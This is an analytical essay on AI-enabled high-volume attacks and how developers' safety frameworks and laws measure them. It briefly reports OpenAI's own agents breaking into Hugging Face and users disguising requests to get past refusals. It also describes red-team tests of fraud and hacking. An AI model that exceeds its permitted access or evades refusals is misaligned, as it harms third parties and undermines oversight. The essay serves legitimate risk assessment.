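# Cheap and numerous AI-assisted attacks: what tests of peak capability miss, and how scale could be assessed

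## Two ways AI can raise harm: a worse attack or more attacks

An AI model can add to the harm that criminals do in two ways. It can enable attacks that were previously impossible or required rare skill, and it can make familiar attacks so cheap that people carry them out far more often. For example, a model could help a small group shut down a regional power grid, which would be a worse attack, or it could let one scammer keep up ten thousand conversations at once, which would greatly increase the amount of an existing crime. The companies that build the most capable models test them for danger before release, and most of those tests concern cases like the power grid.

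### How a test result sets off safeguards

In a dangerous-capability test, testers give a model a task that would be useful to an attacker and record whether the model completes it, or how much it helps a person do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes several forms of these tests for computer attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately weak system. On a cyber range, it works through a simulated network step by step, as an intruder would. In a controlled trial, some participants have the model's help and others use only existing tools such as a search engine. To find the upper limit of what a model can do, testers often examine it before it has safety measures, and they give it hacking software. Peak-capability assessment is testing for the most dangerous single task that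 a model can complete or help complete.

Testers choose tasks using a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, against which targets, by what steps and with what damage. According to the Frontier Model Forum, threat modeling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, and analysts look for precedents in catastrophes such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. They then work out which steps an attacker without AI could not complete, and design tests around those steps.

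*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the remaining steps. Developers use threat modelling to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which access to the model would make someone significantly better at causing severe harm than existing tools do. They then test whether a model is getting close to that threshold. Once the model reaches it, the developer can no longer justify a release by arguing that the model is unable to do such harm, and has to put safeguards in place.

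OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went through this sequence in April 2026. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, while comparable models from February and earlier had never finished it. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", the lower of its two danger levels, added safeguards and opened a trusted-access programme. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of a threshold working as intended. It contrasts the case with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered no equivalent rule because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the higher level, "Critical", which calls for stronger safeguards. The rules behind both levels may soon change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety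 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

### Attacks that do their harm by number

Five kinds of attack matter most when the concern is quantity. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted person or firm to get the recipient to hand over a password or money, or to open a harmful file. Automated fraud uses software to deceive people for money, doing the talking and persuading that used to take up a swindler's time. Swatting is making a false emergency report that sends armed police to the victim's address. In coordinated harassment, many people, or one person posing as many, direct abuse or threats at the same target. Exploiting known software flaws means breaking into systems through defects that are already public, usually ones for which the owner has not yet installed the fix.

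All five are older than today's AI models, but a model may change how much labour and skill they take, and therefore who attempts them. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports that practitioners who police online platforms expected this. Ready-made software kits had already let more people into the scam business, and the practitioners thought generative AI would let in still more, who would attack a wider range of targets. This is an informed expectation about the number of attacks, not a count of them.

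### Attempts, success and loss

For any one kind of attack, the arithmetic is short:

yearly harm = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Anterola and colleagues use this identity for each kind of attack, add up the results, and then subtract the same sum for a world without AI. With N for attempts, p for the success rate and L for the loss, the harm that AI adds is

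(N × p × L with AI) − (N × p × L without AI)

AI can act on any of the three factors, and they need not move together. Take an attack with 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and a loss of $10,000 each time: it costs its victims $100,000 a year. Now let AI multiply the attempts by ten while the hasty, machine-made versions succeed only half as often. The yearly harm rises to $500,000, although each attempt has become worse at its job. (The figures are invented.)

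A peak-capability assessment is mostly about L, because testers want to know whether a very large loss has become possible for the first time. It also gives some information about p, but a result such as 2 successes in 10 attempts is the success rate for a hard task under laboratory conditions, without defenders on the network. N can rise when an attempt takes less money or time, because existing attackers can make more attempts and new attackers can join in. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, list lower costs and larger operations among the main reasons attackers would adopt AI. They argue that capability tests identify a hazard but cover only a small part of how often it will cause harm, and none of the consequences.

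Lukošiūtė and Swanda also give the best reason for caution about N. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A large increase would have been expected if writing the email had been the hard part of phishing. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. Free domain names seem to have mattered more to phishers than help with writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that slow adoption could also explain the pattern, and figures from 2023 cannot show what the models of 2026 do. But whatever the model, making a step easier raises the number of attacks only if that step was the bottleneck, the one that limited how many attacks anyone could complete.

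Experts find N hard to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split it into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change every factor in one attack scenario, and the answers varied much more for quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than for the chances of success. The project modelled nine scenarios in total, partly using AI systems in place of experts. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk across them, and AI seemed to help attackers with both quantity and quality. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which seems right, but the pattern gives no reason to ignore quantity.

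### Model A and Model B

Two imaginary models, with invented figures, show how much the largest loss can differ from the total. Model A adds a 2% chance each year of an attack that costs $1 billion. Model B adds 200 million fraudulent approaches a year, of which one in 2,000 succeeds, each causing a $1,500 loss.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 0.02 | 100,000 |
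| Loss per success | $1 billion | $1,500 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $150 million |

In a peak-capability assessment, testers would see Model A complete, perhaps only occasionally, something that no earlier model could do, and the developer would add safeguards. Model B would write a convincing fraudulent message when asked, but so would the model before it, so testers would have nothing new to report. Yet the expected harm from Model B is seven and a half times as large as that from Model A, even though no single loss exceeds $1,500.

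Model B's lead depends heavily on its success rate. At one success in 15,000 approaches, the two models would cause equal harm. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have defrauded these victims. If four in five of them would have lost the same money to another scammer, the attributable harm, the part that would not have happened without AI, would fall to $30 million.

In an illustration meant to be realistic, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. About 73% of that comes from phishing, fraudulent business email and commonplace malware, but this share reflects their assumptions and is not a finding. They took a global estimate of roughly $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage, whose range spans a factor of ten, and divided it among kinds of attack by their own judgement.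 They call the dominance of small attacks a modelling choice. They also set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, although they suspect that defenders gain most against these same common attacks. The exercise is more useful for showing the difference between measuring harm per year and harm per incident. Yearly harm can exceed $1 billion many times over without any event resembling the single billion-dollar incident that California's AI safety law addresses.

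### What an expected value leaves out

Model B is not seven and a half times as dangerous in every sense that matters. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. They wanted analysts to list what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then plot a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) gives the example of a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.5, which both have an expected loss of 100.

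The curves for Models A and B are very different. Model A causes no losses in 98 years out of 100, but the chance of at least one billion-dollar attack over a decade is about 18%. Model B causes losses of close to $150 million every year. If its approaches succeeded or failed independently, the yearly total would seldom differ from that figure by more than a million dollars. Over ten years, the losses would come to about $1.5 billion, more than a single billion-dollar attack under Model A. A government or a bank can plan for a steady loss more easily than for tail risk, the small chance of a loss far above the average. Tail risk can also ruin an institution that would have survived the same expected loss spread over time.

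Money is also a poor measure of irreversible harm, such as death. Kaplan and Garrick keep loss of life and loss of property on separate axes instead of converting one into the other. Small attacks can cause irreversible harm too. Police who respond to a swatting call may shoot somebody, and an assessment that counts only the cost of the officers' time will miss the most serious harm the call can cause.

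The harm a loss does also depends on who bears it. A billion-dollar loss to an insured company is spread across insurers and shareholders. A $1,500 loss may be an annoyance to one person and leave another unable to pay the rent. Some regulators outside AI take account of differences in vulnerability. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions that American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits when they are near particularly vulnerable people, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons.

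Developers have a decent case for examining peak capability first, because the most extreme harms, though unlikely, may be irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* justifies its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that the company's other safety work covers lesser harms. Koessler and colleagues consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability, but they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability for now because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. A developer that misjudges the risk of fraud can also learn from complaints and tighten its controls, whereas one that misjudges the risk of a catastrophe may not get a second chance. That argument is much weaker when the developer has published the model for anyone to download, since it cannot take the copies back, and even where it can tighten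 controls, the people who complained have already lost their money.

A test of peak capability sometimes also provides evidence about how many attacks an AI system could enable. A system that can carry out a whole intrusion without human help has passed a demanding test of peak capability, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that its operator could also run it continuously against many targets at once. A test of writing phishing messages provides almost no evidence about quantity, because a new model that writes the same message at a tenth of the price gets the same score as the old one. The Forum lists as unresolved how to weigh help that adds up across many novices against help that lets one actor mount a single large attack.

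## How severity thresholds are written, and what they leave out

Whether anyone has to test a model for its effect on small attacks depends on how its developer and the law define the harm they want to prevent. Most safety frameworks and laws use a severity threshold, the level of harm, in deaths or money, that a risk must be able to reach before they cover it. Critics can argue that such thresholds overlook the combined harm of many small attacks. This argument is weak for hacking, fairly strong for fraud, and strongest for harassment and swatting.

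### The definitions in force

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still rating models by it in September 2026, when it classed Astra as Critical. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a type of capability, which means testing for it at each major release and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with older tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs or have no feasible way to put it right. OpenAI currently tracks biological and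 chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The company is rewriting this framework, as Constantin reported, but the reasons have little to do with cheap attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the rewrite to early evidence that Astra might be Critical and to the July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new requirements. They include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

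Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which reached its second version in April 2026, has four criteria that closely resemble OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges drawing on an earlier Meta framework. Meta gives no figure for deaths or financial losses, and counts an outcome as catastrophic if its effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.

Anterola and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, had no cyber threshold when Mythos Preview appeared. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set its cyber threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm can be added up over many attacks, so this measure accounts for small harms better than a count of deaths in one event does. However, restricting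 the threshold to high-impact attacks removes most of that advantage.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, obliges large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The legislature defined this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model's part in the incident also has to take one of three forms:

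- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Theft here includes theft by false pretense, which most people would call fraud.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Like California's law, it covered cases not involving weapons only where a model acted without meaningful human intervention. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

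The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. Signatories have to assess four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also have to look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public safety or fundamental rights.

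OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm, and the one it adopted for legal reasons has a monetary threshold at least 200 times lower.

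### The argument, and where tests come from

The criticism runs as follows:

1. Developers derive their tests from outcomes that reach the severity threshold.
2. The threshold applies to one event, or requires the harm to be immediate.
3. Some harm is large only as the sum of many small attacks.
4. So no test exists that this harm could set off.

Developers mostly work backwards from severe outcomes when they model threats. Meta, for example, lists catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to each one, identifies the abilities an attacker would need from an AI system in each scenario, and tests for those abilities. Under this framework, Meta designs no tests for outcomes that are not on the list.

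Developers run other tests too, but those matter less in the decision to release a model. In one test described in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, an AI attacker adjusted its approach over several turns of conversation to get Muse Spark to produce content that Meta's policies prohibit. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta reported this as a weakness to work on and released the model. By contrast, when Meta found that the model might help people make chemical or biological weapons, it had to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk before it could release the model.

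Like OpenAI, Meta leaves lesser harms to other processes. It also excludes some harms that it calls catastrophic, because they unfold gradually or because people can partly repair them. It describes these as serious and assigns them to its other safety and integrity work. Meta says it chose its criteria mainly so that staff could carry out the framework, using scenarios they can simulate. Testers can copy a corporate network and let a model attack it. It would be much harder to simulate a year of fraud, including the victims, the banks and the criminals who would adapt as the banks did.

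OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is an example of leaving a risk to other processes. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion as a separate risk, but the second does not. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluations beforehand.

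There is a good case for leaving fraud and influence campaigns to "other processes", because the damage depends on who uses the model and how often. A developer that hosts the model can see both in its account records, but can't learn either from a test before release. However, OpenAI and Meta have stated in advance what result would make them hold back a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, and neither company's framework states how much fraud or harassment would lead to the same decision. The other processes may work well, but outsiders have no stated limit to judge them against.

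### One event or a year of events

California's definition fits the critics' description closely. The imaginary Model B causes 100,000 frauds a year, and none of them costs more than $1,500. The statute does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that one automated campaign against a million people is a single incident. The fraud would still have to meet the condition about human oversight. If a criminal picks the targets, checks on the conversations and collects the money, a person is supervising the fraud, and it falls outside the definition however much it brings in. Further automation could remove that obstacle, but the lawyer would still have to show that the many losses were one incident.

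Model B would also miss California's threshold because the total harm is too small. Even if a court treated the whole year as one incident, the $150 million loss would be less than a sixth of the amount required.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not require severe harm to come from a single event. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not either, because it introduces the single-incident level with the word "including", which leaves room for other kinds of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* excludes small attacks mostly because its dollar threshold is so high. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, Model B would need to defraud 133 million people to reach it. Anterola and colleagues' uncertain estimate for public access to a model like Mythos Preview, $67.9 billion a year, is about a third of that threshold, although it is 68 times California's. If cybercrime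 worldwide costs roughly $500 billion a year, a single model would have to increase it by 40% to reach OpenAI's threshold.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is harder to interpret. Most individual frauds would meet it, since the victim loses the money at once and may never recover it. A year's worth of fraud probably would not, because the losses build up over months and people have time to respond. OpenAI and Meta seem to have wanted to single out emergencies, and it is reasonable to reserve the strictest rules for harms that give people no second chance to respond. But having time to respond only helps if someone is measuring total losses and has agreed to act when they rise.

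A rule about single events is a feature of the American state laws, not of company frameworks in general. In OpenAI's framework, the obstacles to counting harm that builds up across many victims are a very high threshold and an ambiguous immediacy requirement. Meta has the same immediacy requirement but lists mass fraud among its catastrophic outcomes, which suggests that the requirement need not exclude such harm.

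### Cheaper can count as new

Some harms are large only when added together. Developers may also miss a long decline in the cost of an attack if they compare each model with the one before it and find no great difference. The written definitions handle this problem better than one might expect.

OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Meta uses almost the same words. Under both definitions, an existing type of crime can therefore become a new risk if AI makes it cheaper. Both also use a fixed baseline. OpenAI suggests tools available in 2021, without frontier AI, and Meta asks what people could do without general-purpose AI. Suppose that three successive models each halve the cost of running a scam. The third model looks only modestly different from the second, but the definitions call for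 comparing the scam's cost with what it was before the first model, and it is now an eighth of that.

This helps only if the risk also meets all the other criteria. Cheaper phishing can be new, plausible and measurable without being severe as OpenAI defines it. Neither company states how far a cost has to fall before the outcome counts as new.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI tracks cybersecurity because a worst-case attack could be severe, but its lower threshold is largely about quantity. A model reaches this threshold, called High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI associates this level with more attacks of existing kinds, enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Its High threshold for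 biology and chemistry also refers to how often attacks with known agents occur. The High threshold is the one that led OpenAI to add safeguards to GPT-5.5.

This is strong evidence that some tests can detect harm that comes from the number of attacks. Once a kind of attack is put in the same category as a possible catastrophe, the safeguards meant to prevent the catastrophe can also hinder smaller attacks. For example, a block on malicious hacking requests applies whether the target is a power company or a dentist's office.

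The coverage is limited, though, because OpenAI reserves Critical for new kinds of threat with no ready precedent. Models that significantly increase existing risks are rated High, so a model that multiplied ordinary attacks by a hundred would still be only High if it enabled nothing new. This matters because High requires safeguards against misuse before release, while Critical requires them during development, and the current text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

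The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has tiers for cyber risk. The lowest includes material help with live operations that use known methods, and OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns that affect several organisations. The next tier concerns scale, but its examples combine a greater volume of existing attacks with technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws. A well-known attack repeated against thousands of poorly defended firms could therefore plausibly fall into the lowest tier.

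Meta's wording is narrower in some respects. Its first cyber outcome, "Cyber 1", is that an attack causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss becomes cheaper or easier. In the accompanying scenario, attackers break into an organisation with ordinary security using much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. "Cyber 2" concerns serious flaws that nobody has yet discovered. Exploiting publicly known flaws across many organisations that have not installed the fix does not clearly fall under either outcome. It could count towards Cyber 1 if one victim's loss were large enough, but Meta does not say how large.

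The tests are less sensitive to quantity than the definitions are. For Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, Meta starts with a set of simple hacking challenges and looks at a score called pass@10, the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten attempts. A model that scores below 75% in every category counts as "moderate or lower" risk. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests are complete. Under simple assumptions, with the same independent chance of success on each attempt, a model that succeeds only 13% of the time reaches that mark:

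1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

A model that succeeds 95% of the time reaches the same threshold as a weaker model that needs about seven times as many attempts for each success. Treating them alike makes sense for a screening test, because it catches models whose ability is still unreliable. But for somebody planning thousands of attacks, the difference may determine whether the plan is worth pursuing. Meta allows evaluators to consider monetary cost but does not require them to.

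For cyberattacks, the gap is mainly in measurement. Developers acknowledge in writing that volume matters and test for abilities that could increase it, but they do not estimate the increase. The gap may be wider for small, cheap models that fall short of the High threshold. These models would struggle against a well-defended company but might be good enough for crude attacks on easy targets.

### Fraud

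Meta's framework for catastrophic risk contains the clearest exception to the critics' argument. Its "Cyber 3" outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss "via scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". The scenario includes phishing, impersonation and "pig butchering", in which a swindler builds a relationship with a victim over a long period before taking their money. It requires AI to expand such schemes for significantly less cost or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. The outcome covers aggregate harm, the sum of harm over many separate attacks, so no individual victim has to lose a catastrophic amount.

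Meta has also given examples of AI systems that would be worrying. One creates and runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts on social media and financial services while avoiding detection. Another moves stolen money through many accounts with little human labour. To assess Cyber 3, Meta plans to study how fraud currently works, find the biggest bottlenecks that AI might remove, and set a test and a threshold for each relevant ability. A critic of peak-capability assessment would ask for something similar.

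Meta's testing so far has been much more limited. The April report on Muse Spark included a test of social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker. The test, developed with an outside group, Charlemagne Labs, simulates conversations over several turns. Muse Spark scored 57.3, ahead of the open models Kimi K2.5 (54.0), Qwen3 (47.2) and DeepSeek V3 (41.2). Meta judged this roughly within the range of comparable models, with no step change in capability, and concluded that Muse Spark did not materially alter the threat from large-scale fraud and scams.

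That conclusion depends on the wrong comparison. The Cyber 3 scenario concerns whether fraud becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, but the scores show only how Muse Spark compares with other AI models. If all of them had made fraud ten times cheaper, each could score about the same as the rest and pass. The fixed baseline in Meta's framework exists to prevent this, but Meta's comparison does not include it.

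Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) describes its Cyber 3 test in more detail. One AI model plays a scammer and tries to persuade another, which plays a sceptical victim, to take an action such as clicking a link or installing software. The 852 scenarios cover seven types of scam and eight kinds of target. A third model rates how believable and consistent the scammer is and how long it keeps up a plausible conversation. The final score, from 0 to 100, is the geometric mean of those ratings. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

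The fall from 57.3 in April to 5.1 in July almost certainly reflects a change in the test or its scoring, because the newer model did better on most of Meta's other cyber tests. The two scores therefore can't be compared to find a trend. Nor are they success rates, so a score of 5.1 does not mean that 5.1% of victims would pay. The test does not measure what a conversation costs, how many an operator could run at once, or whether the system could open accounts and move money. Meta notes that conversational skill is not the most direct limit on the scale of fraud today. It included the test because its other tests covered little social engineering over several turns.

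Meta's test of Cyber 3 measured persuasive skill rather than scale. A related model received fewer checks. The summary scorecard in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* lists only one cybersecurity result, from a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge.

Some protection against fraud comes from other measures. In the April report, the deployed version of Muse Spark refused 99.9% of testers' social-engineering requests, although determined users often get around refusals by disguising what they want. In July, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, before safeguards, was high risk for cybersecurity as a whole. The measures it then took included a system for analysing long-term patterns in users' activity. Such a system might well expose a scam operation whose individual requests look innocent.

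OpenAI has no counterpart to Cyber 3. Its cybersecurity category would cover phishing as one step in breaking into a network, but a scammer who persuades a pensioner to make a bank transfer has not necessarily hacked anything. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a manipulation category, which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. That definition could include such scams, but the examples given are election interference, influence operations and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. OpenAI's approach to this category is still exploratory.

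OpenAI therefore has no threshold that clearly applies to fraud. Meta has a good definition of fraud, but its test measures something else. California's law covers fraud indirectly, as theft by false pretense, but only if the AI acted without meaningful supervision and a single incident cost more than $1 billion.

### Harassment and swatting

None of these texts contains a threshold that harassment or swatting would ordinarily reach. OpenAI tracks neither, and the examples of manipulation don't cover a campaign of abuse against a journalist or an ex-partner, because such a campaign doesn't try to sway public opinion. Meta's three cyber outcomes all require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Harassment mostly causes fear and lost sleep, and drives people to withdraw from public life or move house, so even a very large number of cases might not add up to a significant financial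 loss.

Swatting can kill, so a threshold based on deaths and injuries fits it a little better, but the per-incident count is still a poor match. California requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and a hoax call usually sends police to a single address. Coordinated calls to schools and hospitals might count as one incident, but they would still have to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

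The EU's Code leaves the most room for considering high-volume attacks, because signatories have to consider risks to public safety and fundamental rights beyond the four it lists. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer how its model affects the number of hoax emergency calls. But the Code does not specify a test for this, and a developer can meet its explicit requirements on the four listed risks without looking into it.

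Protection against harassment and swatting therefore depends almost entirely on developers' ordinary content rules and on monitoring after release. Meta's tests of its content rules are separate from the catastrophic-risk part of its April report. These tests can measure how often a model refuses an abusive request, but not whether people who get past the refusals can now threaten a hundred victims in the time it used to take to threaten one.

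## Cost per successful attack

Testers can account for scale in a capability test by recording what each success costs. Most published results give only a success rate, which is hard to interpret without the cost of an attempt. If a model breaks into a test system once in a hundred attempts, a success costs about $1 million at $10,000 an attempt, which few criminals could afford, but only about $100 at $1 an attempt, which almost any of them could. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that builds hacking challenges for testing AI models, proposes also reporting the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

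### From success rate to cost

Suppose someone makes n attempts at an average cost of c, and a share p of them succeed. That person spends n × c in total and succeeds n × p times, so

expected cost per success = (n × c) / (n × p) = c / p

At $1 an attempt and a 1% success rate, a successful attack costs $100 on average. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has only a 63% chance of at least one success, and would need about 300 attempts to raise the chance to 95%.

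Irregular reports results from two of its own challenges, using a model it describes as state of the art. In one, the model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. In the other, it had to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
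| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | about $965 |

The expected costs are $3.81 divided by 0.017 and $40.18 divided by 0.0416. The network challenge has the higher success rate, but each success there costs more than four times as much.

A successful run costs less than an average one because the model stops when it reaches the goal, whereas a failing model continues to the tester's limit, which was 100 steps for the encryption challenge and 1,000 for the network one. The network attack would cost an attacker more than the $7.15 for a successful run, because nobody knows in advance which run will work. For each success, the attacker would also pay for about 23 failures at roughly $41.60 each.

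The limit on each run therefore affects the expected cost. If every successful network run had finished before costing $15, stopping all runs at $15 would have lowered the expected cost from $965 to about $350. Irregular argues that results under a fixed step limit reflect an arbitrary choice as well as the model's ability, and that testers should base the limit on what the relevant attackers could afford.

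Estimates of this kind can also rest on very few successes. A single success in 24 runs would give a rate of about 4.16%. If the figure came from such a result, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from $190 to $38,000.

When no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Irregular still treats zero successes as meaningful, since they may reflect a real limit on what the model can do, but wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up. Failure after $10,000 of spending is much stronger evidence of such a limit than failure after $2.

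If n independent attempts all fail and n is reasonably large, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. Putting that into the formula gives an expected cost per success of at least n × c / 3, or a third of the money already spent. After $2 of failed attempts, the tester can conclude only that a success probably costs more than 67 cents. After $10,000, the figure is about $3,300, which would deter a petty criminal but not a well-funded gang.

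### A model that is only cheaper

The hardest case for peak-capability assessment is a model that is no more able than its predecessor but 100 times cheaper. Irregular points out that an attack that used to cost $100,000 would then cost $1,000, and calls this a legitimate difference in the model's real-world consequences. A test that records only success would miss this difference. A developer can also cut the price of an existing model months after release, when there is no new model to test.

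The argument works best when model fees make up nearly all the cost. Most attacks also need infrastructure, such as servers and accounts, and labour from people who choose targets or check the output. An attacker who succeeds may then have to pay for cashing out, which means turning stolen money or data into money that is safe to spend. Leaving aside the one-off cost of building tools:

full cost per success = (model fees + infrastructure + labour) / success rate + cashing out

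The attacker pays the first three costs on every attempt, including failures, so their sum is divided by the success rate. The attacker pays to cash out only after a success, so that cost is added after the division.

In a hypothetical attack, each attempt costs $1 in model fees, $0.50 in infrastructure and $2 in labour, 1% of attempts succeed, and cashing out each success costs $200. The full cost per success is $550. Making the model 100 times cheaper would reduce this to $451, a fall of 18%. If the model's price stayed the same but it took over all the labour, the cost would fall to $350, so this attacker would save more with a model that needs less supervision than with one that is nearly free.

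### Google DeepMind's cost-collapse argument

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes cost central to assessing cyber risk. It argues that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically cut the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, take a long time or require great skill. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. Such stages have largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups, and automating them could let many more people carry out these attacks.

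To track this, Rodriguez and colleagues propose repeatedly estimating the cost of the same basket of typical cyberattacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. They built their basket partly from Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks. These attempts should not be read as successful attacks, and many were mundane, such as reading up on a published flaw or asking for help with a script.

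The basket has seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to defenders
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

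The researchers then looked for the bottlenecks in each type. They used incident records from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 past attacks. The experts estimated the days of work and direct spending each phase would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

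Preparing the malicious software was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks, with an average cost of about $207,000. Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) was a bottleneck in seven attacks, with an average cost of about $45,000. The final phase, in which attackers pursue their objective, cost an average of $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

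This is one of the few attempts to price an attacker's labour, but its 13 cases are the wrong ones for studying numerous attacks, because the researchers picked them for their exceptionally high impact. They include Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and NotPetya. Investment scams or break-ins at small firms might have quite different bottlenecks. The dollar figures are also based on a Google salary, which few criminals earn, although each phase's share of the labour would be the same at any wage.

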